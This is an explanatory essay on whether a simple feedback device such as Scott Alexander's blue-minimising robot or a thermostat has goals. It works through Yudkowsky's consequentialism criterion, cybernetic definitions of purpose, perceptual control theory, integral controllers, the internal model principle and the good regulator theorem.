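# Goal-directedness without a world model: is a simple feedback robot a consequentialist agent?

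## What is the blue-minimising robot, and what is disputed about it?

The blue-minimising robot is an imaginary machine from Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. It carries a camera and a laser, and it shoots whatever looks blue to the camera. Alexander argued that the robot has no goal and only runs a program, although most people watching it would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded the site, agreed but gave his own reason, which was that nothing inside the robot can predict the results of its actions. Another commenter, who argued from control theory (the study of devices such as thermostats, which act to correct an error), answered that the robot does have a goal.

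They disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Everyday speech is little help, because people use the phrase for several things that usually occur together in humans. For example, a woman goes out for milk, finds the shop shut and walks on to the next one. She acts in a way that tends to get milk into her fridge, she succeeds even though circumstances have changed, and she picks the other shop because she predicts that it will be open. The robot has only the first of these features. It destroys blue things in ordinary surroundings but stops doing so in altered ones, and it never predicts anything.

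### The program and the two tests

Alexander gives the whole program in a few lines. At each step the robot moves forward a set distance and sweeps its camera across the scene, computing the average red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area of the image, and then continues. Otherwise it continues without firing. The program keeps no record from one sweep to the next and does not check whether a shot worked.

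A rule of this kind, which gives a system's action for each thing it has observed, is a policy. "Brake when the light turns red" is part of a driver's policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term more generally, as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each available action. A rule that picks a single action for each history gives that action a probability of 1. The robot's policy is a simple case because it involves no chance and depends only on the latest image. If *b* is the blue value and *θ* the threshold, the robot fires when *b* > *θ* and otherwise moves on.

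From the outside, the robot appears to have a purpose. Alexander suggests that it might be a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells stained with a blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security built to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. In either setting, "it minimises blue" predicts the robot's behaviour well. Alexander then changes the setting twice.

In the first test, the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres away. The camera passes over the projector first, and the laser stays off because the blue value is below the threshold. When the camera reaches the hologram, the value exceeds the threshold and the robot fires, but the beam passes through the image and changes nothing. Alexander has the robot enter the room several times, and it does the same each time. A machine that aimed to reduce the amount of blue would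 shoot the projector. Adding a human-level intellect that understands holograms perfectly would not change the robot's behaviour as long as the old program still controlled the laser.

For the second test Alexander puts a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that white looks black, red looks green and blue looks yellow. Yellow things now register as blue, so the robot shoots them and leaves blue things alone. It does not fire at the person who comes to fit the lens, unless that person is wearing blue. It does not try to undo the change or compensate by shooting whatever now appears yellow.

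The tests disrupt different steps in how the robot destroys blue objects. In the hologram room, the camera correctly detects blue light, but firing no longer removes it. With the lens in place, firing still destroys things, but the wrong ones. In both cases the outcome changes even though the robot follows exactly the same policy as before.

### Why a more complicated goal does not help

One could answer that the robot has a goal and that "minimise blue" was just a clumsy description of it. The usual way to make such a description exact is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. Suppose a traveller can reach the airport by a cheap bus, which makes her miss the flight one time in ten, or by an expensive taxi, which never does. She scores catching the flight by bus at 10, catching it by taxi at 8 and missing it at 0. The bus is then worth 0.9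 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, more than the taxi's 8, so she should take the bus. If missing the flight is a disaster that she scores at −50, the bus is worth only 9 − 5 = 4, and she should take the taxi. The better choice changes even though her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. That is why Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that an agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function and not just a ranking.

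Alexander considers whether some such function would fit the robot. He tries a deliberately clumsy one: minimise the colour that your current visual system represents as blue, except where holograms are concerned. He rejects it as "overfitting a curve", a phrase from statistics. A curve with enough bends can pass through any ten points on a graph, provided no two lie one above the other, but it is usually useless for predicting where the eleventh will fall. The clause about holograms is like one of these bends. Someone adds it after seeing what the robot did in the hologram room, and it does not help predict what the robot will do in the next room.

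Readers of the post tried the exercise too, and their attempt is more persuasive than Alexander's one-line verdict. One proposed that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another replied that a robot facing a blue-tinted mirror would shoot itself and never be able to shoot again. A third argued that the preference survives, because a wrecked robot no longer sees blue either. But if the camera were indestructible and the laser were not, the robot would still fire at the mirror, and from then on it would see blue and be unable to shoot. It might instead prefer to see blue and *try* to shoot, but it would fire just as readily if the shot were going to damage the program that makes it try. The third reader then conceded that talk of goals did not fit. The only description that still fit was the program itself, and a "goal" that can only be stated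 by reciting the program adds nothing to it.

Alexander therefore concludes that the robot is a behaviour-executor and not a utility-maximiser. A behaviour-executor carries out fixed responses whether or not they serve any outcome, while a utility-maximiser does whatever leads to the outcomes it scores highest, and so changes its responses when the old ones stop working. On his account, any goal in the story belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and was lost once the department's engineers had turned it into code. Crediting the robot with that goal confuses two levels, the designers' purpose and the robot's program.

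Alexander's post about the robot opens a series on human motivation, and he had people in mind as much as machines. A later instalment, *To what degree do we have goals?* (2011), puts many other things in the same class as the robot. A river runs downhill without wanting to get there, and a heart speeds up during exercise without wanting to supply the body with blood. His most awkward example is the computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV*. He has not seen its code and doubts he could understand it, but he predicts its moves rather well by assuming that it wants to win. For example, he expects an attack if he leaves a border city undefended, and pikemen if he builds too many mounted units. He still calls the opponent a behaviour-executor. So for him, the robot's behaviour being predictable in ordinary surroundings from "it minimises blue" is not evidence that it has a goal.

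### What Yudkowsky added

Yudkowsky commented that the robot is not a consequentialist because it has no model of the world with which to predict what its choices would cause. He added that the robot "doesn't seem to steer the universe any particular place" once its surroundings vary, because nobody built a "future-steering engine" into it. Eleven days later, Alexander quoted the remark about steering the universe under Yudkowsky's name in *To what degree do we have goals?*.

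A "consequentialist" here is a system that picks actions because it predicts that they lead to outcomes it ranks higher. The term does not refer to the ethical theory of the same name. Arbital lists four abilities such a system needs, which are predicting the results of different actions, ranking those results, searching for actions whose predicted results rank high, and outputting the actions found. A person who wants a well-lit room and thinks of installing a solar panel does all four. So does a chess program that looks many moves ahead, though only within the game. The blue-minimising robot outputs actions but does not predict, rank or search.

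By this standard, a *Civilization* opponent that searches forward through possible moves is a consequentialist about the game, regardless of what Alexander supposed, while one that follows a very long list of rules is not. A human player might never notice the difference, so the quality of a system's play does not settle whether it is a consequentialist.

People who build world models use the term in several senses. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to models of how a system changes over time, video generators, simulators learned from data, and models that predict observations and actions together. Some writers hold that even a policy implicitly contains a model. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

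The question about the robot needs a narrow definition of a world model. Here, a world model is something inside a system that can be used to predict what would follow from an action, including an action the system does not take. For example, a driver with a street map in her head can work out where a left turn would bring her and then turn right. The system may have learned its model, or a programmer may have written it in. A program that has learned only how clouds tend to drift from one frame of a film to the next does not qualify, because it cannot predict the effects of actions. A policy does not qualify merely because it works well, or every competent system would have a world model by definition and there would be nothing left to dispute.

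With the words fixed, Yudkowsky's two sentences contain three separate claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

He claims that the robot has no world model. In the sense of "world model" used here, this is true, because Alexander built the robot that way. Its program compares one number with another and contains nothing that represents a shot or its effect. The belief that blue readings come from blue objects and that lasers destroy them was the designer's. Someone might argue that the threshold rule embodies this belief, but the rule can't be used to predict what would happen if the laser hit the projector instead.

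He also claims that the robot does not steer the world towards any particular outcome once the context changes. This is a claim about behaviour, so checking it requires knowing the robot's surroundings as well as its program. Alexander later illustrated the idea with an example from his own diet. With a cookie in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. But if the cookie were replaced by a red button that teleported one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it, and he would happily press a green button that removed the urge altogether. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. The test is to offer another route to the same outcome and see whether the system takes it. In the hologram room, disabling the projector would be another route to less blue, but the robot never takes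 it.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than it looks, though, because it consists of two imagined changes that Alexander chose in order to make the robot fail. The robot would still shoot blue objects whether they were large or small, on the left or on the right, there from the start or newly arrived. Yudkowsky was right to hedge with "doesn't seem to", because whether the robot steers depends on which changes of context one counts, and perhaps on how many.

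The last part of the claim is the word "because". Yudkowsky holds that the robot fails to steer because it lacks an "engine", which presumably means a world model together with some machinery that chooses actions by consulting it. Alexander's variant with the helpless intellect suggests that the machinery is needed as well, since there the knowledge is present and the laser is no better aimed. But the main claim is that there is no steering without a model, and of the three parts this one most needs testing. The robot is not enough to test it, because a single case that lacks both a model and steering cannot show that one absence causes the other, and this robot may just be a poor example of a machine without a model.

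If the robot had a counter and an extra rule to fire at the nearest grey box when the blue is still there after three shots, it would clear the hologram room while still predicting nothing. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that the foresight has only moved to whoever wrote the rule, and that the next unforeseen room will defeat the robot again, whereas a machine with a model could work out a remedy on the spot. This is a conjecture about how far rules without prediction can go. Refuting it would require a device that has no world model and still brings about the same result from many starting points and despite disturbances that nobody listed for it in advance. The control theorist in the thread thought that such devices were common and that most houses have one, the thermostat.

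## Does a feedback loop have a goal?

A wall thermostat turns the heating on when the air at its sensor gets too cold and off when the air is warm enough. It predicts nothing, but it will keep a living room close to 20°C through a frost, a crowded party and an open window, and its designer did not have to foresee any of them. If keeping a result steady is enough for having a goal, then a system can have a goal without a world model.

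### Purpose as feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the classic argument for this view to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that purposeful animals and machines can both correct what they are doing according to how far they still are from a goal. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this comparison between animals and machines among American philosophers and psychologists of the preceding decades, some of whom already used thermostats as an example.

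Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored what is inside a system and sorted behaviour by what an observer can see. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its target will be, and non-predictive if it responds only to where the target is now.

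Only some machines count as purposeful on this scheme. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not toward any final condition. A gun serves the purpose of whoever fires it, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo does count as purposeful, because it turns when its target ship turns.

The feedback here is negative, meaning that the signal opposes the error. Even so, a machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, swing back too hard and overshoot further on the other side, until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.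 The comparison with machines was therefore more than a loose way of speaking, because it gave physiologists a hypothesis to test.

The last step is the important one for the dispute about the robot, because it separates purpose from prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, and there is no evidence that it works out where a moving source will go next. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either. A cat chasing a mouse does, since it runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted all three as purposeful, so Yudkowsky's requirement that a system predict the results of its choices would rule out much of what they called purpose.

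Rosenblueth and colleagues' "prediction" is also weaker than his. The cat has to extrapolate the mouse's path, but it doesn't have to predict the results of its own alternative actions. Throwing a stone at a moving target comes closer, because the thrower also has to predict the stone's path, which depends on the throw. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this second-order prediction.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

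The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if "behaviour" is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also complained that nobody had defined "correlation", which in ordinary use covers almost any relation between two things. He later said his difficulty was identifying the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

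Suppose an empty car with its engine running rolls across a car park and stops against a wall. The car supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the wall, but nobody would say that it had been trying to get there. If any state in which a process ends can count as its goal, then having a goal doesn't distinguish goal-directed processes from any others that come to an end.

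*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's objection and a reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, in its October 1950 issue. The reply's best example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was driving. The example answers part of the objection, because the pursuing car turns when the man turns, whereas the runaway car would have hit whatever stood in its way. The two cars therefore differ in how they respond to changes, not only in where they end up.

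But, as Nahas notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener also loosened their scheme to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This seems to me a mistake only if "purpose" is meant to explain something, because physics already fully explains the needle's behaviour.

 The needle is a useful case all the same, because any account of goals has to say how it differs from a torpedo.

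The definition also has trouble with absent targets. A dog may dig for a bone that someone removed yesterday. The dog cannot reach any final relation to that bone, yet it is surely digging for something. Whatever makes this digging purposeful has to be in the dog, so a description that leaves out the inside of the system cannot account for it.

### What a controller controls

William Powers, an American control theorist, wrote in the late 1970s that none of the arguments about inner purposes, including his own, had settled the matter, because all of them were qualitative. His perceptual control theory, set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), treats a goal as a quantity inside the system.

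The theory describes a loop with five parts. The perception, *p*, is the value that the system senses. The reference, *r*, is the value at which it would stop acting. The error is the difference, *r* − *p*. The output, *o*, is what the system does to its surroundings in response to the error, and the disturbance, *d*, is everything else that affects the perception. In the simplest case the output is proportional to the error, so that *o* = *G*(*r* − *p*), where *G* measures how strongly the system reacts. The perception is the sum of what the system does and what the world does, so *p* = *o* + *d*. Putting the two equations together gives

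*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

If a heater has a reference of 20°C and a *G* of 99, and the house would be at 5°C without heating, the temperature settles at (1980 + 5) / 100 = 19.85°C. On a cold night that would bring the unheated house down to −5°C, it settles at 19.75°C. A ten-degree drop in the unheated temperature therefore lowers the perceived temperature by only a tenth of a degree. A household thermostat only switches the heating on and off, but its average effect over an hour or so is much the same.

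Nothing in this loop represents the weather. The heater puts out more heat on the cold night because the error is slightly larger, and it would do the same if an open window made the error larger.

Powers applied the scheme to people by stacking loops, with the output of a higher loop setting the reference of a lower one. For example, a driver's goal of staying in her lane sets a position for the steering wheel, which sets how hard her arms should pull. The goal at each level is a reference value that exists whether or not the system ever reaches it, so the scheme can handle the dog example, at least in principle.

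Powers described a way to find out what a system is controlling, which he called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses a variable and calculates how far a given push would move it if nothing resisted. Then she pushes. If the variable moves as far as she calculated, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, she looks for the action that is cancelling the push. She also checks that the system can sense the variable, by blocking that sense and seeing whether the resistance stops.

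A toilet cistern, which *The Things We Do* uses to introduce feedback, easily passes the test. If someone scoops out a jug of water, the float drops, the valve opens and the level recovers. With the float tied up, the level stays low. The compass needle fails because, although it returns to north after a brief knock, it does nothing to cancel a steady push. If someone holds a magnet beside it, the needle settles at a new angle set by the combined magnetic forces and stays there until the magnet is removed.

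### The thermostat and the candle

In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a control theorist addressed as Richard applied this vocabulary to Alexander's machine. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. The designers had a goal of their own, but he argued that the robot can have one too. In his view, running a program doesn't rule that out any more than being made of atoms does.

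Alexander replied that he could find no such variable in the program. He saw only a stimulus, the colour blue, and a response, firing. These are terms from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains what animals do by the stimuli they receive and the responses they have learned. He also argued that a robot with the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to build cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimising robot would not try to stop the hacker.

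The control theorist thought this notion of a goal was too broad and vague to start a science with, so he turned to the thermostat. A thermostat taken off the wall is a pure stimulus-response device. An experimenter can set its sensor to any temperature and watch the switch open and close. Once the thermostat is back on the wall, she can no longer set the sensor's temperature freely, because the heating responds to whatever she does and changes that temperature in turn.

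Suppose it is 5°C outside and the heating is adding 15 degrees to keep the room at 20°C. Someone lights a candle that warms the air around the sensor by 3 degrees. The sensor briefly reads 23°C and the heating cuts back. The system settles when the sensor reads 20°C again, with the rest of the room at 17°C and the heating adding only 12 degrees. A visitor who knew nothing about the thermostat would find that lighting a candle makes the room colder. She could not explain this until she discovered the loop, however much data she had on candles and cold rooms. If a much stronger flame added 20 degrees at the sensor, the heating would shut off completely and the sensor would still read 25°C. She could learn the system's limits from this, but not what it normally does.

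The candle also shows that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, not the temperature of the room, even though the householder bought it to regulate the room.

Alexander accepted the point about thermostats but not about his robot, writing that he and the control theorist now agreed that the thermostat was a control system and the robot was behaviourist. The control theorist had granted that Alexander designed the robot to be as close as possible to stimulus and response. But the programs alone do not seem to justify the distinction. "If the reading is below the threshold, close the switch" and "if the reading is above the threshold, fire the laser" have the same form. If only one of them belongs to a controller, the reason must be in the surroundings. The control theorist had also appealed to the surroundings, saying that the robot was a control system because shooting at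 blue objects in its environment destroys them.

Commenters also argued about whether perceptual control theory is good psychology. Alexander had found examples only for simple motor tasks, and he distrusted its supporters' claim that statistical tests are useless for studying living control systems. Another reader dismissed one of the theory's supporting papers as a mathematical sham. These are serious objections to the theory as an account of human behaviour, but the thermostat example does not depend on that theory.

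The thermostat is already a problem for Yudkowsky's "because". It steers its sensor reading back to the same value without a world model, though its design may amount to one in some looser sense. It can do this only when the disturbance shows up at the sensor and the heating is strong enough to cancel it.

### Pushing on the robot

An experimenter can use the same test to find out what, if anything, the robot controls. The control theorist proposed the number of blue objects. Another commenter suggested that a follower of Powers ought to say the *perception* of blue, which for this robot means the amount of blue in the camera's image. The two usually rise and fall together, so the experimenter has to change one without changing the other.

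| Push | Blue objects in the room | Blue in the camera's image |
|---|---|---|
| Place a blue ball in view | Rises, then falls back | Rises, then falls back |
| Place a blue ball behind a screen | Rises and stays up | Does not change |
| Fit the inverting lens and place a yellow ball in view | Does not change | Rises, then falls back |
| Project a hologram of a blue ball | Does not change | Rises and stays up |

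In an ordinary room with everything in plain sight, the robot counteracts disturbances to both the number of blue objects and the amount of blue in its image. The screen is evidence that it isn't controlling the number of blue objects, since it does nothing about a ball it cannot see. The lens is evidence that it controls the amount of blue in its image, because it brings the blue reading back down by destroying something yellow. With the lens, as with the candle, the reading stays under control while the thing the owner cared about does not.

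With the hologram, firing no longer changes what the camera sees next, so the loop is broken and the robot controls neither variable. It is most like a thermostat whose boiler has run out of fuel. The control theorist, who expected such cases, said that a robot among blue objects that lasers cannot harm is still a control system, but faces a disturbance it cannot overcome. He compared arguing about the label to asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table. This is fair for a robot that spends a few minutes among holograms. But a robot with the same program that only ever encountered holograms would never control anything, and an engineer could not tell the two robots apart by reading their code.

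Even in the ordinary room, the robot is a poor controller. It moves forward after every sweep, so a blue ball will eventually drop out of view even if the laser is unplugged. To measure what the firing achieves, the experimenter therefore has to compare the robot with a copy whose laser is unplugged, on the same route. The robot fires again after a miss only if the ball is still in view on the next sweep. It also doesn't respond to blue values at or below *θ*, so its reference is not really zero.

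Alexander had a different objection to the idea that the robot minimises its perception of blue. If that were its goal, he said, it would shoot its own camera once and then sit still. The commenter who had suggested the idea replied that systems need not pursue their goals efficiently. A thermostat is an example. A candle under the sensor would keep the reading up with much less fuel than heating the whole house, but a thermostat, like other feedback controllers, has only the output its builder gave it and does not search for better means. Alexander was expecting the robot to do that search, which is one of the abilities of a consequentialist.

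Nahas raises a more basic doubt about whether the goal belongs to the machine at all. He argues that a goal must belong to an agent, and that an artefact's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. An animal stays alive by regulating its temperature, whereas a thermostat gains nothing from a warm room. The test cannot settle whose goal it is, because the result does not depend on who chose the reference value or who benefits. It can show that something keeps a variable near a value, which is all the control theorist meant by a goal.

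On that definition, Alexander was willing to say that his robot has goals. He offered to restate his thesis to say that its goals are not "context-independent and reflective". The thermostat also fails this standard, because it lets the room go cold if someone puts a candle next to the sensor.

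## Can a controller succeed without a model of what it controls?

Richard Kennaway argued in a LessWrong post, *Without models*, that a device can hold a room at 20°C without anything inside it representing the room. He said that almost everyone assumes otherwise when they first meet control systems. He did not deny that a controller can contain a model, and engineers often build one in, for example to cope with a long delay between an action and its effect.

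Kennaway's examples were the thermostat and a car's cruise control. A cruise control senses the car's speed and moves the accelerator according to how far that speed is from the set value. It does not sense the slope of the road or the wind, and it has no representation of how the engine responds to the accelerator. The engineer who chose its settings had to know about engines but did not put that knowledge into the device. Kennaway had also written a simulation of a walking robot that finds food on hilly ground. Its six-legged version ran on 44 simple controllers and had no model of anything except its own geometry, but people who watched the robot thought it planned its way round the hills.

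Some readers objected that Kennaway had not made clear what a model was. One proposed that a controller has a model of its surroundings whenever its state helps an outsider to describe them. The thermostat would then have a model, because an outsider can learn the temperature from its sensor reading. Kennaway replied that a thermometer also has a model in this sense but controls nothing. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching the heating, and that rule does not stand for anything outside. He used "model" to mean signals inside the controller that relate to one another as the corresponding things outside do.

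### A heater that keeps a running total

The proportional heater in the last section never quite reached its reference of 20°C, because it needed a small error to produce any heat at all. A different rule removes the error completely. Let *T* be the room temperature, *T_out* the temperature outside, *u* the heating and *d* any other source of warmth, such as guests or sunshine. Time is in hours, and *u* and *d* are in degrees per hour. The room obeys

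*dT/dt* = −*k*(*T* − *T_out*) + *u* + *d*,

where *k* measures how fast the room loses heat. The heater obeys

*du/dt* = *g*(*T_ref* − *T*),

where *T_ref* is the reference temperature and *g* is a positive number that the manufacturer sets. The controller raises the heating for as long as the room is too cold and lowers it for as long as the room is too warm. Its output is therefore a running total of past errors, and engineers call a component that keeps such a total an integrator.

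Suppose *d* and *T_out* are constant. If the system settles, *u* stops changing (*du/dt* = 0), so the heater's equation gives *T* = *T_ref* exactly. The room's equation then gives *u* = *k*(*T_ref* − *T_out*) − *d*. With *k* = 1 per hour and 5°C outside, the heating settles at 15 degrees per hour for an empty room, or 12 if guests are adding 3.

It remains to show that the system does settle. Write *e* = *T* − *T_ref* for the amount by which the room is too warm. Differentiating the room's equation and substituting the heater's gives

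*e*″ + *ke*′ + *ge* = *d*′,

where each prime stands for a rate of change. For a constant disturbance the right-hand side is zero, and the equation is the same as for a weight on a spring with friction, where *k* is the friction and *g* the stiffness. The weight comes to rest at zero for any positive *k* and *g*. The heater therefore brings a draughty room and a well-insulated one back to exactly 20°C, although its rule contains no value for *k*, *T_out* or *d*.

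But it is slow. If *g* = 0.2 per hour squared and the guests all arrive at once, the room warms to about 22.3°C after two hours and is still almost a quarter of a degree too warm after twelve hours. A host who expected the guests could have turned the heating down before they came.

The disturbance may also grow steadily, as when the sun gets stronger through the morning. Then *d* = *rt*, where *r* is now the rate of growth, not the reference value. The right-hand side becomes *r*, and the error settles at *e* = *r*/*g*. With *r* = 0.1 degree per hour squared and *g* = 0.2 per hour squared, the room stays half a degree too warm for as long as the sun keeps strengthening and the heater has output left to cut. To offset the strengthening sun, the heater must reduce its output by 0.1 every hour. It does so only in response to an error, and an error of half a degree, multiplied by 0.2, gives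 that reduction.

A larger *g* shrinks the error but makes the room less steady. At *g* = 20 the lasting error is only 0.005°C, but after any sudden change the temperature swings up and down about every 85 minutes, with each peak about half as high as the one before. A better remedy is to add a second integrator, so that *du/dt* = *g*(*T_ref* − *T*) + *w* and *dw/dt* = *h*(*T_ref* − *T*). Then *w* can settle at −*r* and keep lowering the heating with no error. But the temperature settles only if *h* is less than *kg*. With *h* = 0.1 this design works in the room above, where *kg* = 0.2. If the owner insulates the room until *k* = 0.4, *kg* falls to 0.08 and the temperature swings grow. The designer therefore needs to know roughly what *k* is, even though the controller contains no value for it.

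### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general result of this kind, known to engineers as the internal model principle. It seems at first to contradict Kennaway. Paunonen and Pohjolainen state that a controller keeps working despite changes in the thing it controls if and only if it contains, for each dimension of the output, a copy of the dynamics of whatever generates the outside signals.

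"Dynamics" here means the law by which something changes. A constant disturbance has a rate of change of zero, and a single integrator follows the same law when the error is zero, since *du/dt* = 0. A steadily growing disturbance has a constant rate of change, and so does the output of two integrators when the error is zero. To cancel the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature exactly, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

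The reason is clearest in the version that Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, sets out for plain sets and functions. He assumes that regulation is perfect, that the whole system settles from any starting state, and that nothing outside affects the controller except through the error. Once the error has gone, the controller runs on its own. Yet its output must go on cancelling the disturbance, which may still be changing. The controller's own motion therefore has to reproduce the disturbance's motion. (He also needs a technical condition to ensure that the copy is complete.)

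This does not refute Kennaway, because the copy is of the source of the disturbance and not of the room. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the assumptions of a standard version of the principle, that this source receives no input from the controller. The heater can't make the sun brighter, for example. A copy of something the controller can't affect can't be used to predict the effects of the controller's actions, so an internal model in this sense is not a world model.

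In the heater example, predicting how warm the room would get with another five degrees per hour of heating requires *k*, which is not in the controller. The controller's only information about how heating affects rooms is the sign of *g*. If someone connected the same controller to an air conditioner, so that a higher *u* meant more cooling, it would drive the room further and further from 20°C.

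Baltieri and colleagues also ask whether the internal models of control theory are the same kind of thing as those that cognitive scientists attribute to brains, which update beliefs in the light of evidence. They prove that one can always interpret the first kind as a peculiar special case of the second, in which the "belief" changes over time to keep up with the outside world but does not depend on what the system observes. A clock keeps up with the sun in much the same way, without any input from it. Wonham himself writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence".

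The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. The proportional heater has no integrator, and its small lasting error would satisfy almost any householder.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A more famous result seems harder to reconcile with Kennaway's position. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that model-making is necessary for regulation. They expected their theorem to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive would have to model its surroundings.

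In the theorem, events in a system and a regulator's responses to them together determine the outcomes. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and larger when outcomes are more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as small as possible.

Suppose a caretaker has to keep a hall comfortable on cold, mild and hot days. He turns on the heating when it is cold and the cooling when it is hot, and on mild days he can either open a window or run a fan. If the hall is always comfortable, the entropy of the outcome is zero, even if he tosses a coin on mild days to choose between the window and the fan. But with the coin, the weather no longer determines what he does. If he instead opens the window on every mild day, the hall is just as comfortable and his action depends only on the weather.

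Conant and Ashby's proof supposes that an optimal regulator's responses to the same event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. By always choosing the response that leads to the outcome that is more common overall, the regulator would make the outcomes less varied and lower their entropy, so it was not optimal after all. Every response that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can keep just one of them without changing the outcomes. It then has a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

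But the caretaker could follow his rule from a card on the wall without knowing what a fan does. His rule is a policy, and the theorem does not show that he has a world model. The word "every" in the title is also too strong, since Conant and Ashby grant that some optimal regulators are not models, although they add that these are all unnecessarily complex, like the caretaker with his coin.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that merely passed on its input would count as a model. A commenter also objected to entropy as the measure of success, since a hall always at 40°C scores as well as one always at 20°C. Wentworth thought this less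 serious, because one can define the outcome variable so that lower entropy means better results.

Conant and Ashby called feedback, or regulation by error, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. Their example is a cow, whose brain increases heat production when her blood cools. If a stream of icy air blows past her, however, her brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in her sken have already detected the cold. This is a fair criticism of the heater, which let the guests warm the room by more than two degrees, but it is not an argument for world models. A heater with a second sensor outdoors and a fixed rule for cold nights would also act before the room cooled, without predicting anything.

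### When a regulator does have to store something

Wentworth's repair adds a condition under which a regulator must keep real information about the world. The regulator receives information in two stages and can carry only a memory of the first stage into the second, when the new information determines which decision it faces.

For example, a commuter reads the weather forecast at breakfast and later passes a shop that sells umbrellas. Getting wet would cost her £10. If the chance of rain is *p*, going without an umbrella costs her £10 × *p* on average, so she should buy one if the price is lower than that. If umbrellas always cost £5, she only has to remember whether the chance of rain was above 50%. But if the price could be anything up to £10, she has to remember the chance itself. At £3.50, she should buy an umbrella if the chance is 40% but not if it is 30%, and for any two different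 chances there is a price at which she should buy with the higher one but not the lower.

Wentworth proves the general result that if the later decisions are varied enough, and the regulator decides optimally while storing as little as possible, then its memory must match the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. The regulator may encode these probabilities in any way. Wentworth was unsure whether his earlier result, about regulators with imperfect information, also held when the aim was to minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved it for that case.

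This theorem doesn't apply to the heater because the heater always faces the same decision. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees knowledge only of the state of the world, not of what actions do. The commuter can remember a 40% chance of rain without knowing that umbrellas keep people dry. Theorems about agents that pursue many different goals are meant to fill this gap.

### A model in the eye of the observer

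One of Kennaway's critics made a subtler argument. For a standard class of problems, the best simple controller gives exactly the same outputs as an ideal reasoner that starts with a full probabilistic model of the system, so one could say that the controller implicitly contains that model. But the critic noted that the same controller can be the best one for several different problems. To work out which system it implicitly models, one first has to decide what signal it is meant to follow and how heavily to penalize its errors, and the controller doesn't contain that information.

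In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) build this dependence on an observer into their theorem. The observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together. The agent is a good regulator if there are some starting states from which the pair stays within that set forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly as it acts and receives sensor readings.

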